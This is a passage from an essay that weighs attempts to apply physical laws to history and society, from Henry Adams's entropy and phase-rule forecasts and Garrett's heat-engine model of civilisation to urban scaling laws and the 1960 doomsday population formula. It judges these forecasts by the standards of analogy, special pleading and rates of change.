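In *Henry Adams: Scientific Historian* (1952), William Jordy assumed that Adams meant his argument seriously and blamed its faults on Adams's poor grasp of science. Keith Burich rejected that reading in *Henry Adams, the Second Law of Thermodynamics, and the Course of History* (1987). He thought Adams had set his colleagues a riddle that none of them solved.

Burich's evidence is good. Adams wrote to a friend that he had kicked his fellow historians in the stomach to get a response out of them. He told another correspondent that "they would prove me wrong if they were to show any reaction to me". He called his science a joke and asked for a competent critic to annihilate him. The *Letter* also contains hints of this, since Adams admits he "slightly exaggerated" the conflict between physicists and evolutionists. He had also read more physics than Jordy allowed.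 In his copy of a book by Lucien Poincaré, he marked a passage explaining that irreversibility depends on the laws of probability.

Burich goes further and argues that Adams chose the second law because it rests on the random motion of molecules, and that he wanted to show that history is a series of unpredictable explosions, of which the Gothic cathedrals were one. But when a huge number of molecules move at random, the gas as a whole behaves very regularly. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, and their random motions average out so well that its pressure is steady to within about one part in a hundred billion. The randomness of molecules therefore gives no reason to expect surprises in history.

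If Adams was joking, he may have meant the argument as a *reductio ad absurdum*, which draws an absurd conclusion from a set of premises to show that one of them is false. Step 3 would be the one to give up. But that wouldn't help people who have repeated the argument in earnest, and it is not certain that Adams meant none of it. Burich (1991), in *Henry Adams' Annis Mirabilis*, traces his gloom to the events of 1900, when he was writing to John Hay, the American Secretary of State, about the Boer War and the Boxer Rebellion. Adams thought that the European powers were wasting their strength on revolts they could not control. He then spent years looking through scientific books for theories to fit, and the second law gave him what Burich calls a convenient metaphor. He seems to have had the conclusion about ten years before the *Letter*. (He also tried to date the phases of history, which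 is a separate problem.)

### Civilisation as a heat engine

Tim Garrett, an atmospheric physicist at the University of Utah, built a far more careful model, with a premise that others can check. He presented it in *Are there basic physical constraints on future anthropogenic emissions of carbon dioxide?* (*Climatic Change*, 2011). A heat engine takes in energy, does work with part of it and gives off the rest as heat. Garrett treats the whole of civilisation as a heat engine that does work on itself. The work makes civilisation larger, and a larger civilisation needs more energy.

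To turn this into numbers, he adds up the value of everything the world has ever produced, corrected for inflation, using estimates that reach back some two thousand years. Call this running total C, and call the power that the world uses now a. Garrett's central claim is that the two are proportional:

a = λC

He found λ, the constant that links them, to be 9.7 ± 0.3 milliwatts per 1990 US dollar. So every $1,000 of production, in 1990 dollars, adds 9.7 watts to the power the world needs from then on.

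The laws of thermodynamics have no term for money, so the equation is a bridge principle that Garrett has to support with data. He found that the ratio of a to C had stayed nearly constant for decades while both grew a great deal. Someone who doubted his conclusions could examine that finding and be persuaded by it, so his argument is much stronger than Adams's.

Some of his conclusions about policy nevertheless come straight from the equation. The total C grows each year by that year's production, P. Differentiating both sides with respect to time gives:

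da/dt = λP, or P = (1/λ) × da/dt

Dividing the first version by a gives the growth rate of energy use, λ × P/a. P/a is the world's production per unit of energy, a common measure of efficiency. In the model, greater efficiency therefore makes energy use grow faster. Garrett concluded that saving energy doesn't reduce consumption in the long run, and that just holding carbon dioxide emissions steady would take the equivalent of about one new nuclear power station a day.

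Under the equation, a thousand dollars spent on insulating a loft adds 9.7 watts to the world's power needs for ever, and so does a thousand dollars spent on an electric oven. If λ is the same for everything people buy, insulation can't lower energy use, but whether it does is what the two sides disagree about. A defender can reply that the household will spend the money it saves on heating on something else that uses energy, such as a flight. Economists call this the rebound effect and have measured it in many settings. It is sometimes large, but using a fixed λ means assuming its size instead of measuring it.

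The steady ratio is weak evidence for the equation. World energy use grew by a little over 2 per cent a year in the four decades after 1970, and a bank deposit that paid the same interest would also have kept a steady ratio to it, even though the deposit had no effect on energy use. The total C is especially smooth, because one year adds only two or three per cent to it and it can never fall. Comparing yearly changes is a harder test, since it removes the growth that the two series share.

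The second form of the equation makes that comparison, and it implies that production is negative whenever energy use falls. The International Energy Agency estimated that global energy demand fell by about 4 per cent in 2020, when governments closed much of the world economy to slow the Covid-19 pandemic. That is a fall of roughly 0.75 terawatts (trillion watts). Dividing it by λ gives production for the year of about minus 77 trillion dollars at 1990 prices. Actual production shrank by a few per cent and was still worth tens of trillions of dollars. The equation also gives a negative figure for 2009, when energy use dipped after the financial crisis.

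A defender might say that the equation describes long periods and that single years are noisy. On that view, 2020 does only modest damage to the equation, since the ratio of a to C fell by only six or seven per cent. But the policy conclusions come from the equation for yearly change, so a defender who gives up that form for short periods has to show how long a period must be before it holds. Alternatively, the defender could define real production as whatever makes the equation true. Civilisation would then have lost 77 trillion dollars of wealth in 2020 by definition, and no measurement could count against the model. The first section describes the same move, in which someone says that by "entropy" they just mean disorder.

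*Climatic Change* published two critical responses in the same volume. In *Psychohistory revisited*, Danny Cullenward, Lee Schipper and two colleagues disputed the model and its use for forecasting emissions. The title refers to a fictional science in Isaac Asimov's novels, used to predict the fate of a galactic empire by treating its people like the molecules of a gas. In *Is accurate forecasting of economic systems possible?*, Irene Scher and Jonathan Koomey argued that physical forecasts succeed because the structure of a physical system stays the same over time. An economy's structure changes as people invent machines, pass laws and alter their habits. Their argument is close to Popper's point that prophecy works only for isolated and recurrent systems, and it applies to ordinary economic models as much as to Garrett's.

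Garrett continued to defend the model in later papers. In one, published in *Earth System Dynamics* in 2015, he used the model with economic data from the 1950s to calculate how fast world production and energy use would grow between 2000 and 2010. By his measure of skill, it did more than 90 per cent better than assuming that the earlier trends would continue. This counts in his favour, because a definition alone could not have produced it. But Garrett built the model after 2000, when he could already see much of the record he was testing it on. He also warned that the coming century may be harder to forecast, because mid-twentieth-century discoveries of fossil fuel had driven much of the growth.

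### When is an exception fair?

Garrett applies his equation only to the world as a whole, not to Britain or Japan, where energy use has fallen for years at a time while the economy grew. Is this restriction special pleading?

Scientists often limit their laws to certain conditions. Water boils at 100°C at sea level, and finding that it boils at 90°C in the mountains doesn't refute this, because air pressure falls with height. Anyone can measure the pressure without boiling water, and the explanation predicts the boiling point at every other altitude. An exception is fair if it has support apart from the case it was brought in to explain and leads to new predictions that come true, but special pleading meets neither condition.

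Astronomers ran into this problem twice in the nineteenth century. By the 1840s Uranus was straying from the path that Newton's theory of gravity predicted. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling Uranus off course. He calculated where the planet should be, as John Couch Adams had done in England with a similar calculation. In September 1846 Johann Galle in Berlin found Neptune within one degree of Le Verrier's position, on the first night he looked.

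In 1859 Le Verrier reported that Mercury's orbit, too, differed from predictions. Its closest point to the Sun was shifting by 38 arcseconds a century more than the known planets could explain (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). He proposed another unseen body, between Mercury and the Sun. A country doctor said he had seen it cross the Sun's face, and the supposed planet became known as Vulcan. Astronomers looked for it during eclipses and on the dates when it was expected to cross the Sun again. A few reported sightings, but nobody could confirm them. In 1915 Albert Einstein showed that his new theory of gravity accounted for the shift, by then measured at 43 arcseconds a century, without an extra planet.

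Neptune and Vulcan had about equal merit as hypotheses when Le Verrier proposed them. Either would have saved Newton's theory, and he inferred each from the discrepancy it was meant to explain. Both times he kept the law of gravity and added a planet, which changed what Popper called the initial conditions. Astronomers later found Neptune with a telescope, but decades of searching failed to find Vulcan. Vulcan was a reasonable guess in 1859, but anyone who still insisted on it by 1900 was making excuses for Newton's theory.

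Garrett's restriction does well on the first half of the test. Britain closed many factories and now buys goods from abroad, so part of the energy that supports life in Britain appears in other countries' statistics. Trade records show this independently of his equation. The restriction also suggests that national figures should move closer to Garrett's line if each country's energy use includes the fuel burned abroad to make its imports. Researchers already compile such accounts. If the figures stayed as scattered as before, trade would be a poor explanation for the exceptions.

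Even if it is fair to restrict the law to the world economy as a whole, the restriction leaves only one case as evidence for the law, because there is only one world economy and it has only one history. Popper made the same objection to inferring a law from the history of life.

Someone might also argue that 2020 should be exempt because a pandemic is not normal. This has independent support, since lockdowns grounded aircraft and emptied roads while many people kept working from home. But accepting this explanation means accepting that production and energy use need not move together when people change how they live, as critics of a fixed λ had said.

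The *Letter* contains cruder exemptions. Adams observed that historians like to describe a new people as fresh fuel thrown on the burnt-out energies of an empire. This is the special pleading about empires described in the first section, with fuel as the excuse. To avoid it, a historian would need a way to recognise the fuel before the revival, and nobody has offered one.

Adams also attributed a demand for special treatment to his opponents. His imaginary evolutionist claims that man alone can consciously reverse the degradation of energy, and his physicist refuses to make "an exception in favor of man". The physicist is right to refuse, but the evolutionist doesn't need an exception, because progress doesn't break the second law. People build cathedrals and write books by using up food and fuel, and total entropy rises as they do it.

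### Exempting nature but not industry

Some environmental writers hold a similar belief but exempt plants and animals instead. Floyd examined an article in the journal *Futures* in which Fricker argued that cutting waste and raising efficiency can bring only limited benefits, because waste is disordered and therefore high in entropy. Fricker wrote that natural processes restore order and that "only solar energy and life can do this". He concluded that human technology must be compatible with natural processes.

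To pass the test, Fricker would need a physical difference between living things and machines that explains why the law applies to them differently. Floyd could not see how anyone would distinguish them. A plant building sugars from sunlight and a refrigerator cooling food both lower entropy in one place and raise it by more elsewhere. Fricker mentions that life works "far from equilibrium", which is true in that a continuing flow of energy keeps it from reaching equilibrium, but the same is true of a blast furnace.

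The exemption also conflicts with ordinary industrial practice. If only life and sunlight could reduce entropy locally, no factory running on coal could separate a mixture or grow a crystal. But refineries routinely purify copper from about 99 per cent to 99.99 per cent, and semiconductor firms grow single crystals of silicon as long as a person is tall.

Floyd describes a popular story in which living systems create order and industrial ones destroy it. Its tellers select the evidence that fits, counting a forest's growth but not its rotting logs, and industry's slag heaps but not its telephone networks. Forests and cities both build things up and break things down, and both disperse energy the whole time. The tellers also treat people who run a factory as outside nature, though people are living things and the same rules should apply to them.

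Fricker may still be right about what industry should do. A forest reuses most of its nutrients because fungi and bacteria live on dead leaves, while many factories send their waste to landfill because no one makes a living from it. Anyone can observe this difference without using the concept of entropy. From it we can also predict that industry will recover materials wherever somebody can profit from doing so. Recyclers in the United States already recover nearly all the lead from old car batteries, which are easy to collect and cheap to melt down.

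## What makes an analogy between nature and society strong or strained?

Fungi live off dead leaves, much as recyclers live off dead car batteries. This one similarity is enough to support a prediction about industry, even though a forest and a scrapyard don't look much alike. Other comparisons between nature and society list many more similarities but don't support any predictions. The philosopher Mary Hesse tried to explain the difference in *Models and Analogies in Science* (1966), and much of the later work on the subject starts from her book.

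### Which similarities matter

One of Hesse's examples was the physicists' picture of a gas as a collection of billiard balls. Gas molecules move and collide as the balls do, and these known similarities make up the positive analogy. Billiard balls have colour and molecules don't, and such known differences make up the negative analogy. (Hesse took both terms from the economist John Maynard Keynes.) The neutral analogy consists of the features of billiard balls that nobody has yet confirmed or ruled out in molecules. New predictions come from this third group, and research gradually moves these features into the other two. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Niels Bohr's model of the atom, which worked well for hydrogen but failed for atoms with more than one electron.

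The strength of an analogy depends on whether its similarities are relevant to the prediction, not on how many there are. Hesse required a causal connection between the known similarities and the predicted one, and no known difference in anything essential to that connection. *Analogy in the natural sciences* (Bartha, 2015) sets out in a table her example of someone wondering whether there are people on the moon. The Earth and the moon are both spherical, but the moon has no atmosphere. Because people need air to live and the shape of the moon doesn't help them survive, this difference outweighs the similarity, and would outweigh twenty more that were equally irrelevant to survival.

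Some similarities give no support to an analogy's conclusion, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) shows. "Has the same colour as" and "has the same length as" follow the same logical rules. If one swan matches a second in colour and the second matches a third, then the first matches the third, and the same is true of lines and length. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but that is no reason to think lines of the same length do. A similarity can even count against the conclusion. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, so some have suggested that they might live on Mars. Mars today is more like Antarctica than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago was. But cold hinders life, so the case for life is stronger for the earlier Mars.

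Hesse's demand for a known cause is slightly too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the electricity in his laboratory, and he suggested that pointed metal rods would attract lightning too. He couldn't explain why the properties went together, so he proposed an experiment. Bartha's later account allows for cases like this. He requires a clear connection, in the first case, between the known similarities and the predicted one, and some reason to think the same connection could hold in the second case. The connection may be causal, statistical or mathematical.

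In *Analogy*, the philosopher John Norton (2011) doubts that any general rule can separate good analogies from bad ones. He argues that an inference by analogy is justified by a particular fact that is true of both things. Through his telescope, Galileo saw points of light on the dark part of the moon, just beyond the edge of the sunlit part. Mountain peaks on Earth catch the sun before the valleys do, so he concluded that the moon has mountains. He was right because light and shadow work the same way in both places. The analogy with Earth fails for the moon's low areas, which resemble seas but contain no water. Norton points out that false analogies in textbooks look obviously false only because we already know how they turned out.

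### Is technological progress like a gas?

We can test Ray Kurzweil's comparison of inventors with gas molecules by asking what makes a gas predictable and whether the same thing happens among inventors. Kurzweil (2006) used the comparison to support his claim that, although he couldn't predict how particular projects would turn out, he could give the cost of a unit of computing in 2010, or of sequencing one letter of DNA in 2012, and would probably be right. He repeated it in 2011, in *Kurzweil responds*, after Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and Mark Greaves challenged his forecasts. By then he was explicit that he was claiming only a regularity that emerges from many small events, as the gas laws do, and not a law of physics.

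A gas is predictable because of averaging. If the speeds of N molecules vary independently, some will be faster than expected and others slower, and the deviations mostly cancel. The typical error of the average is 1/√N times the spread of a single molecule's speed, which is why the pressure of a litre of air is so steady.

Averaging works for some social quantities too. Suppose a life insurer has a million customers, each with a one per cent chance of dying this year. It can expect 10,000 deaths and will typically be out by only about 100, even though it can't tell which customers will die. Customers have hardly anything in common with molecules, but averaging works here because their deaths are nearly independent in an ordinary year, and no other similarity is needed. In an epidemic the deaths are no longer independent, and the estimate may be out by thousands.

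To see how much independence matters, suppose N equally important firms each make some progress every year, and the progress of each varies around its expected value with standard deviation σ. The correlation between any two firms is ρ, which is 0 if they vary independently and 1 if they move in lockstep. The variance (the square of the standard deviation) of their total progress has two parts. Each firm contributes σ², and each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs of firms contributes ρσ². Dividing the sum by N² gives the variance of the average:

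variance of the average = σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/N]

As N grows, the second term in the brackets shrinks toward zero while the first stays constant, so the spread of the average never falls below √ρ times the spread of one firm.

| Number of firms | Spread of the average if ρ = 0 | Spread of the average if ρ = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 32% of one firm's | 44% of one firm's |
| 100 | 10% | 33% |
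| 10,000 | 1% | 32% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 32% |

If the correlation between any two firms is just 0.1, the average of a million firms is no steadier than the average of ten independent ones. The figure of 0.1 is only an illustration, but even at 0.001 the average would fluctuate about 3 per cent as much as a single firm, which is enormous by the standards of a gas.

Even gases become less orderly when their molecules stop varying independently. Near 31°C and 73 atmospheres, carbon dioxide reaches the point where liquid and gas become indistinguishable, and the positions of its molecules become correlated over long distances. Its density then fluctuates so much from place to place that the clear fluid turns milky, even though the kind and number of molecules haven't changed.

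Firms and researchers behave in correlated ways because they hire from one another, read the same papers, buy machines from the same suppliers and borrow at interest rates that rise and fall together. Nearly every developer of large language models adopted the transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers published in 2017. Unlike molecules, people also read forecasts and act on them. In the late 1990s, telecommunications companies repeated a claim that internet traffic was doubling every hundred days, or growing about twelvefold a year. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko found that it was doubling roughly once a year. Companies that planned for the higher figure laid far more cable than their customers needed, and after 2000 many of them failed at around the same time.

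Correlation doesn't always make progress more erratic. From the 1990s, chip makers published joint roadmaps of what each part of the industry had to achieve and by when, which probably helped keep them on schedule. In that case, the smooth curve comes from coordination, and it could end if the firms abandoned the plan or all met the same obstacle. Someone who attributes the smoothness to averaging will look for the wrong warning signs.

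The relative size of the parts also matters. No molecule accounts for a noticeable share of a gas's pressure. But if one firm makes half of an industry's chips and a hundred others share the rest equally, the industry's total output will vary at least half as much, in percentage terms, as that firm's output, even if all the firms vary independently.

Even if averaging worked perfectly and brought total progress close to its expected value, a forecaster would still need to know what that value will be in ten years. Physicists can calculate the expected pressure of a gas. If they double the absolute temperature of a thin gas in a sealed rigid tank, the pressure doubles. Kurzweil has no such equation linking the pace of invention to conditions that anyone can measure beforehand. He takes the growth from past curves and calls it the law of accelerating returns. If his twenty years of forecasts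 were as accurate as he says, they are a reason to trust those curves for a while longer, but the analogy with gases doesn't make that reason any stronger.

### Spencer's universal law

Kurzweil also describes technology as a continuation of the process that produced the human species. The English philosopher Herbert Spencer had made a broader claim of this kind in *Progress: Its Law and Cause* (1857). He held that everything develops from the simple and uniform to the complex and varied. A cloud of gas becomes a solar system, a fertilised egg becomes an animal, and a tribe in which everyone does much the same work becomes a nation of specialists. Spencer thought all these changes happened because every force produces more than one effect, which makes things more varied over time. He concluded that progress was "not a thing within human control, but a beneficent necessity".

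The cause he proposed is real, but it doesn't by itself produce the growing variety he needed. A drop of ink falling into a glass of water has many effects, including a splash, ripples and curling threads, but an hour or two later the water is an even pale blue. Whether variety grows or disappears depends on the process. In an embryo, cells that carry the same genes become different because they switch on different ones. In an economy, people specialise when they can sell what they make to enough customers and buy the other things they need. These two processes have little to do with each other, so we can't use what we know about embryos to predict how economies will develop.

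One difference is that economies can reverse. After Roman rule ended in Britain in the early fifth century, people largely stopped using coins and making pottery on the wheel. Spencer called changes in this direction "dissolution" and accepted that it would eventually undo what evolution had built. But a law that covers both directions can't be used to predict either one unless it includes a way to tell which is coming.

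### Great men as variations

Thirty years before his letter to Henry Adams, William James attacked Spencer's view of history in a lecture to the Harvard Natural History Society. Spencer had ridiculed the idea that great men change societies. He argued that a great man is a product of his society and its past, so the real explanation must lie in those conditions. In *Great Men and their Environment* (1880), James replied that conditions behind every event can't explain why one event happened and not another. If a boy kills a sparrow with a stone, the Milky Way is in a sense among the causes, since a universe without it would have been different everywhere, but anyone who wants to protect sparrows should stop the boy.

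James then offered an analogy of his own. Charles Darwin had separated two questions that earlier biologists had treated as one: what makes an animal differ from its parents, and what preserves the difference. Tall trees help a long-necked giraffe survive, but they didn't give it the long neck. James said societies treat exceptional people the same way. He thought the causes of genius were hidden in physiology and had almost nothing to do with social conditions. Once a genius has appeared, society adopts or rejects him, and if it adopts him, he changes it.

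James used this distinction against the writer Grant Allen, a follower of Spencer, who had claimed that geography alone accounts for the differences between nations. By Allen's reasoning, if the people who settled in Hamburg and Timbuktu had swapped places, each group would have become what the other is now. James answered that a condition can be necessary for a result without being enough to produce it, as breaking eggs is for an omelette. If the trade routes of the Aegean were enough to produce Greek thought, the Phoenicians should have produced it too. He also cited the naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace, who found that Borneo and New Guinea are very alike in climate and landscape but have very different animals.

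James was less careful with his own examples. He wrote that Sardinia had more natural advantages than Sicily but a much duller history, "simply" because nobody with enough patriotism and ability had been born there. His only evidence that such leaders were missing is the dull history their absence is meant to explain. A better test would need a way to recognise ability in people who never had a chance to use it.

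James's analogy also depends on new ideas arising independently of what society needs, as Darwin's variations arise independently of what the animal needs. This is doubtful for many inventions. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. Le Verrier and John Couch Adams both calculated the position of Neptune, and Wallace thought of natural selection without knowing that Darwin had. People who work on the same problem with the same instruments often find the same answer, so Spencer was closer to the truth in these cases. James was more convincing when he remarked that if Shakespeare had died in infancy, no other mother in Stratford would have had to produce a duplicate.

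So an inventor's early death may matter less to the history of technology than a playwright's does to the history of drama. This gives some support to people who forecast technology, but it doesn't give them a law. Long before Popper, James insisted that even the laws of physics "deal with ifs". He thought a student of society could have predicted, at most, that Germany and Italy would probably unite if somebody managed to start the process. Spencer's philosophy of evolution had no such conditions, and James called it a "metaphysical creed" presented as science.

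### Do cities scale like animals?

Spencer and James could both pick the examples that suited them, but anyone who compares a city to a living body can check the comparison against the figures that statistical offices publish for hundreds of cities.

In 1932 the biologist Max Kleiber reported that an animal's resting energy use rises roughly as its mass to the power 3/4. If one species is twice as heavy as another, it uses about 1.7 times as much energy, or 16 per cent less per kilogram. In 1997 the physicist Geoffrey West and two ecologists proposed that larger animals use less energy per kilogram because of the branching networks, such as blood vessels, that supply every cell. Biologists still argue about both the exponent and the explanation. Cities also have networks that supply everyone in them, so an analogy between animals and cities at least starts from a possible shared cause.

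Luís Bettencourt, West and three colleagues tested it in *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities* (2007). For each quantity Y, such as total wages, they fitted this formula to the figures for many cities:

Y = Y₀ × P^β

P is a city's population, and Y₀ is a constant. If the exponent β is 1, the quantity is proportional to population. Bettencourt and his colleagues found an exponent of about 0.83 for the road surface of German cities and 0.77 for petrol stations in the United States. Larger cities therefore need less of these per person, much as larger animals need less energy per kilogram. But they found 1.12 for wages in American cities, 1.16 for serious crime and 1.27 for new patents, and they treated social and economic output in general as having an exponent of around 1.15. At that value, a city with twice the population produces 2.2 times as much, or 11 per cent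 more per person. Animals have no counterpart to this, and their hearts beat more slowly the larger they are, whereas people tend to walk faster in larger cities. The data therefore supported the analogy for networks but contradicted it for output, which needed a separate explanation. The one they gave was that people in large cities have more contact with one another.

These exponents depend on where each city's boundary is drawn. The City of London, the old financial district, has about 9,000 residents and more than half a million jobs, so dividing its output by its residents would give an absurdly high figure. Boundaries around whole cities can cause a milder form of the same error. If they leave out more commuters in large cities than in small ones, the exponent will be too high.

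In *Constructing cities, deconstructing scaling laws* (2015), Elsa Arcaute and colleagues defined the cities of England and Wales in thousands of ways, by varying how densely people had to live and how many had to commute to the centre. Most quantities were roughly proportional to population whichever definition they used. Where the exponent differed from 1, it changed considerably with the boundaries. Bettencourt and José Lobo replied in *Urban scaling in Europe* (2016), using areas that statisticians had drawn consistently around where people live and work. The larger countries of western Europe roughly fitted the theory, though each had too few cities for a firm conclusion, and the pattern became clear only when they pooled the countries. The theory is about people who meet regularly, so it is reasonable to insist on boundaries that enclose them. But Arcaute and her colleagues had also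 used commuting to define cities, and a law whose exponent changes this much with the boundaries is a poor basis for precise forecasts.

In *Urban scaling and the regional divide* (2019), Marc Keuschnigg and two colleagues used Swedish population registers, which follow individual people, to study what produces the extra output. They found the usual pattern in total wages, but social contact could account for only about half of it. Much of the rest arose because highly productive people move to large cities. This matters to a government that hopes to raise national income by enlarging its cities, because a city that grows by attracting talented people takes them from elsewhere.

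Even a reliable exponent describes how cities of different sizes compare, not how one city changes as it grows. Jules Depersin and Marc Barthelemy compared the two in *From global scaling to the dynamics of individual cities* (2018), using data on traffic delays in 101 American cities from 1982 to 2014. When they pooled all the cities and years, delays rose faster than population, as a scaling law would suggest. But individual cities followed varied paths that had little to do with the overall curve. A city's delays depended on its history as well as its size, so a mayor couldn't use the exponent to predict how another 100,000 residents would affect traffic.

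## Why do laws of nature say so little about when?

The exponent for traffic delays was no use to a mayor planning for the next few years, because it came from comparing cities and contained no rate of change. The second law of thermodynamics also contains no rate of change, since no symbol in Clausius's formula, dS ≥ δQ/T, stands for time.

Some physical laws give times when combined with measured constants. Half of any sample of carbon-14 decays in about 5,700 years, and a pendulum one metre long takes about two seconds to swing out and back. The first prediction uses the measured half-life of carbon-14, and the second uses the measured strength of gravity. The second law and natural selection don't supply a rate, so anyone who forecasts from them has to find one elsewhere.

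### Why diamonds last

At room temperature and pressure, graphite is a more stable form of carbon than diamond. Turning 12 grams of diamond into graphite would raise total entropy by about 10 joules per kelvin, so the second law favours the change. Yet the diamonds in rings don't turn into graphite, and many mined diamonds are more than a billion years old.

Four strong bonds hold each atom of a diamond in place, and the atoms can't rearrange into the flat sheets of graphite without breaking some of those bonds. Chemists call the energy needed to start a reaction its activation energy, or energy barrier. Heat can supply this energy. At about 2,100°C, with no air to burn in, a small diamond turns into graphite within minutes.

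The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius proposed a formula in 1889 for how the speed of a reaction depends on its barrier:

rate = A × e^(−E/RT)

E is the energy barrier for one mole of the substance (about 6×10²³ molecules), T is the absolute temperature and R is the gas constant, 8.314 joules per mole per kelvin. A is roughly how often each molecule would react if there were no barrier. For a molecule that rearranges itself without help from others, 10¹³ times a second is a typical value, and at 25°C it gives these times:

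| Energy barrier | Average wait before a molecule reacts |
| --- | --- |
| 80 kJ/mol | 10 seconds |
| 100 kJ/mol | 9 hours |
| 120 kJ/mol | 3 years |
| 160 kJ/mol | 35 million years |

Raising the barrier from 80 to 120 kilojoules per mole slows the reaction about ten-million-fold. The energy the reaction releases doesn't appear in the rate formula, so nobody can work out a reaction's speed just from how strongly thermodynamics favours it. A bottle of hydrogen peroxide keeps for months in a bathroom cabinet, but a drop of blood makes it foam at once. An enzyme in the blood gives the peroxide a route with a lower barrier, though the starting material, the products and the energy released are the same.

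Coal has been able to burn in air ever since it formed, but most of Britain's lay underground for some 300 million years before anyone dug it up. The second law of thermodynamics was the same throughout, so to explain why people burned so much coal in the nineteenth century, a historian needs to know about pumps, railways and the price of firewood.

Natural selection doesn't determine when a trait will evolve either. In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from nearly identical cells and kept them in identical conditions. Their broth contained citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't feed on when oxygen is present. One population evolved the ability to use it after more than 30,000 generations, and the other eleven still lacked it long afterwards. The waiting times differed so much under the same law and conditions because the change depended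 on rare mutations that happened to occur in one flask.

### Matching the rate to the forecast

The simplest test for mismatched rates is to divide the change a forecast needs by the speed of the process behind it. Henry Adams's *Letter* of 1910 emphasized the cooling of the Sun. Lord Kelvin had estimated that the Sun would last some millions of years more, and astronomers now expect it to grow brighter and make the Earth uninhabitable in about a billion years. A century is a tiny fraction of either figure, so the Sun's eventual fate gave Adams no reason to expect decline within his readers' lifetimes.

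A correct rate can also mislead if it was measured under different conditions. For example, a rate measured at 2,100°C would wrongly predict that the diamonds in a jeweller's shop will turn to graphite within hours. Forecasters risk the same error when they apply a rate from one century to another, or take it from a different process, as some do when they measure AI progress against evolutionary time.

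When a process has several steps in a row, the slowest usually determines how long the whole takes. Suppose chemists need one year to find a promising drug and doctors need six years to test it. Finding drugs ten times faster shortens the total from seven years to just over six. Someone forecasting from the first step alone would expect new medicines ten times as often, which is far too many unless the trials also sped up or many more of them ran at once.

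### Henry Adams sets a date

Adams finished his essay "The Rule of Phase Applied to History" on 1 January 1909, a year before the *Letter*. In it he calculated when human thought would reach its limit. The essay appeared after his death, in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma* (1919).

Adams took his title from the physicist Willard Gibbs. Gibbs's phase rule gives the number of conditions, such as temperature and pressure, that an experimenter can vary independently without making one of the phases of a substance disappear. For pure water the number is three minus the number of phases present, so ice, liquid and vapour can exist together at only one temperature and one pressure. The rule doesn't specify how long a phase lasts. Hatch writes in *History, Science, and Metaphor* that Adams understood the rule to mean that a substance passes from one phase to the next with nothing in between.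 Adams expected history to change just as suddenly.

Adams thought that a Religious Phase had given way to a Mechanical Phase around 1600. He expected an Electric Phase to follow, and then an Ethereal Phase, named after the ether that physicists then believed carried light. To find out how long these would last, he needed a law of acceleration. He first compared thought to the comet of 1843 falling towards the Sun. But he estimated that society had become a thousand times more powerful between 1800 and 1900, which was much too fast for a comet, so he tried electricity instead of gravity.

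Adams wrote that electricity obeys a "law of squares". In physics, this law relates electric force to distance, so doubling the distance between two charges reduces the force between them to a quarter. Adams turned it into a rule about time. Each phase's average speed would be the square of the previous phase's speed, and each phase would last for the square root of the previous phase's length.

The Mechanical Phase had lasted 300 years, from 1600 to 1900. The square root of 300 is about 17.3, which Adams rounded to seventeen and a half, so the Electric Phase would end in 1917. The square root of 17.5 is about 4, so thought would reach "the limit of its possibilities in the year 1921". If the Mechanical Phase lasted another hundred years, until 2000, the next two phases would last 20 years and about four and a half years, and the limit would arrive in about 2025.

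Adams called the difference between these two versions negligible. The last phase is only a few months longer in the second, but the final date moves by more than a century. He also suggested that the Mechanical Phase might have ended around 1870, when the dynamo came into use. By his rule, the later phases would then have lasted about 16 years and 4 years, and thought would have reached its limit in 1890, long before he wrote the essay. The date therefore depends almost entirely on a historian's opinion of when the Mechanical Phase ended.

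The predicted length of the Electric Phase also depends on the unit of time. If we keep 1600 and 1900 as the start and end dates but count in months, the Mechanical Phase lasted 3,600 months. The square root of 3,600 is 60, so the Electric Phase would last 60 months, or five years.

| Unit | Mechanical Phase | Electric Phase | Ethereal Phase | Limit of thought |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Days | 109,573 | 331 days | 18 days | December 1900 |
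| Months | 3,600 | 5 years | 8 months | August 1905 |
| Years | 300 | 17 years | 4 years | 1921 |
| Decades | 30 | 55 years | 23 years | 1978 |
| Centuries | 3 | 173 years | 132 years | 2205 |

This happens because the square root of a length of time is not a length of time. A real law of this kind would have to include some fixed interval, τ:

length of next phase = √(τ × length of last phase)

With τ in the formula, the answer would be the same in any unit, because anyone who switched from years to months would convert τ too. Similarly, a pendulum's swing takes a time of 2π√(L/g), where L is the pendulum's length and g is the strength of gravity, which is the same number of seconds whether you measure in feet or metres. Adams left τ out, which amounts to setting it to one year, but he gave no reason why the history of thought should depend on how long the Earth takes to go round the Sun.

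The arithmetic also continues past 1921. After the four-year phase, the rule gives phases of 2 years, 1.4 years, 1.2 years and so on forever, getting ever closer to one year. Adams stopped after the Ethereal Phase because it was the last on his list.

In *A Law of Acceleration*, a chapter of his autobiography dated 1904, Henry Adams adopted the rule of squares but admitted that "Any other formula would do as well". The same chapter makes a better-founded claim, that the useful power people got from coal had doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900. This trend was real, but Adams treated it as a law of acceleration, which "cannot be supposed to relax its energy to suit the convenience of man". Ten more doublings would have multiplied the world's use of coal power about a thousandfold by 2000. Coal output actually rose about sixfold, and even with engines and power stations becoming several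 times more efficient, the total increase was far less than a thousandfold.

### A population formula that reaches infinity

Half a century later, three researchers at the University of Illinois obtained a date from figures that anyone could check. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, fitted a formula to estimates of the world's population:

N = 1.79×10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

N is the number of people and t is the year. As t approaches 2026.87, the denominator approaches zero and N grows without limit. The .87 corresponds to 13 November 2026, which is a Friday and Heinz von Foerster's birthday. Yakovenko (2025) explains in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* that the exact day was a joke.

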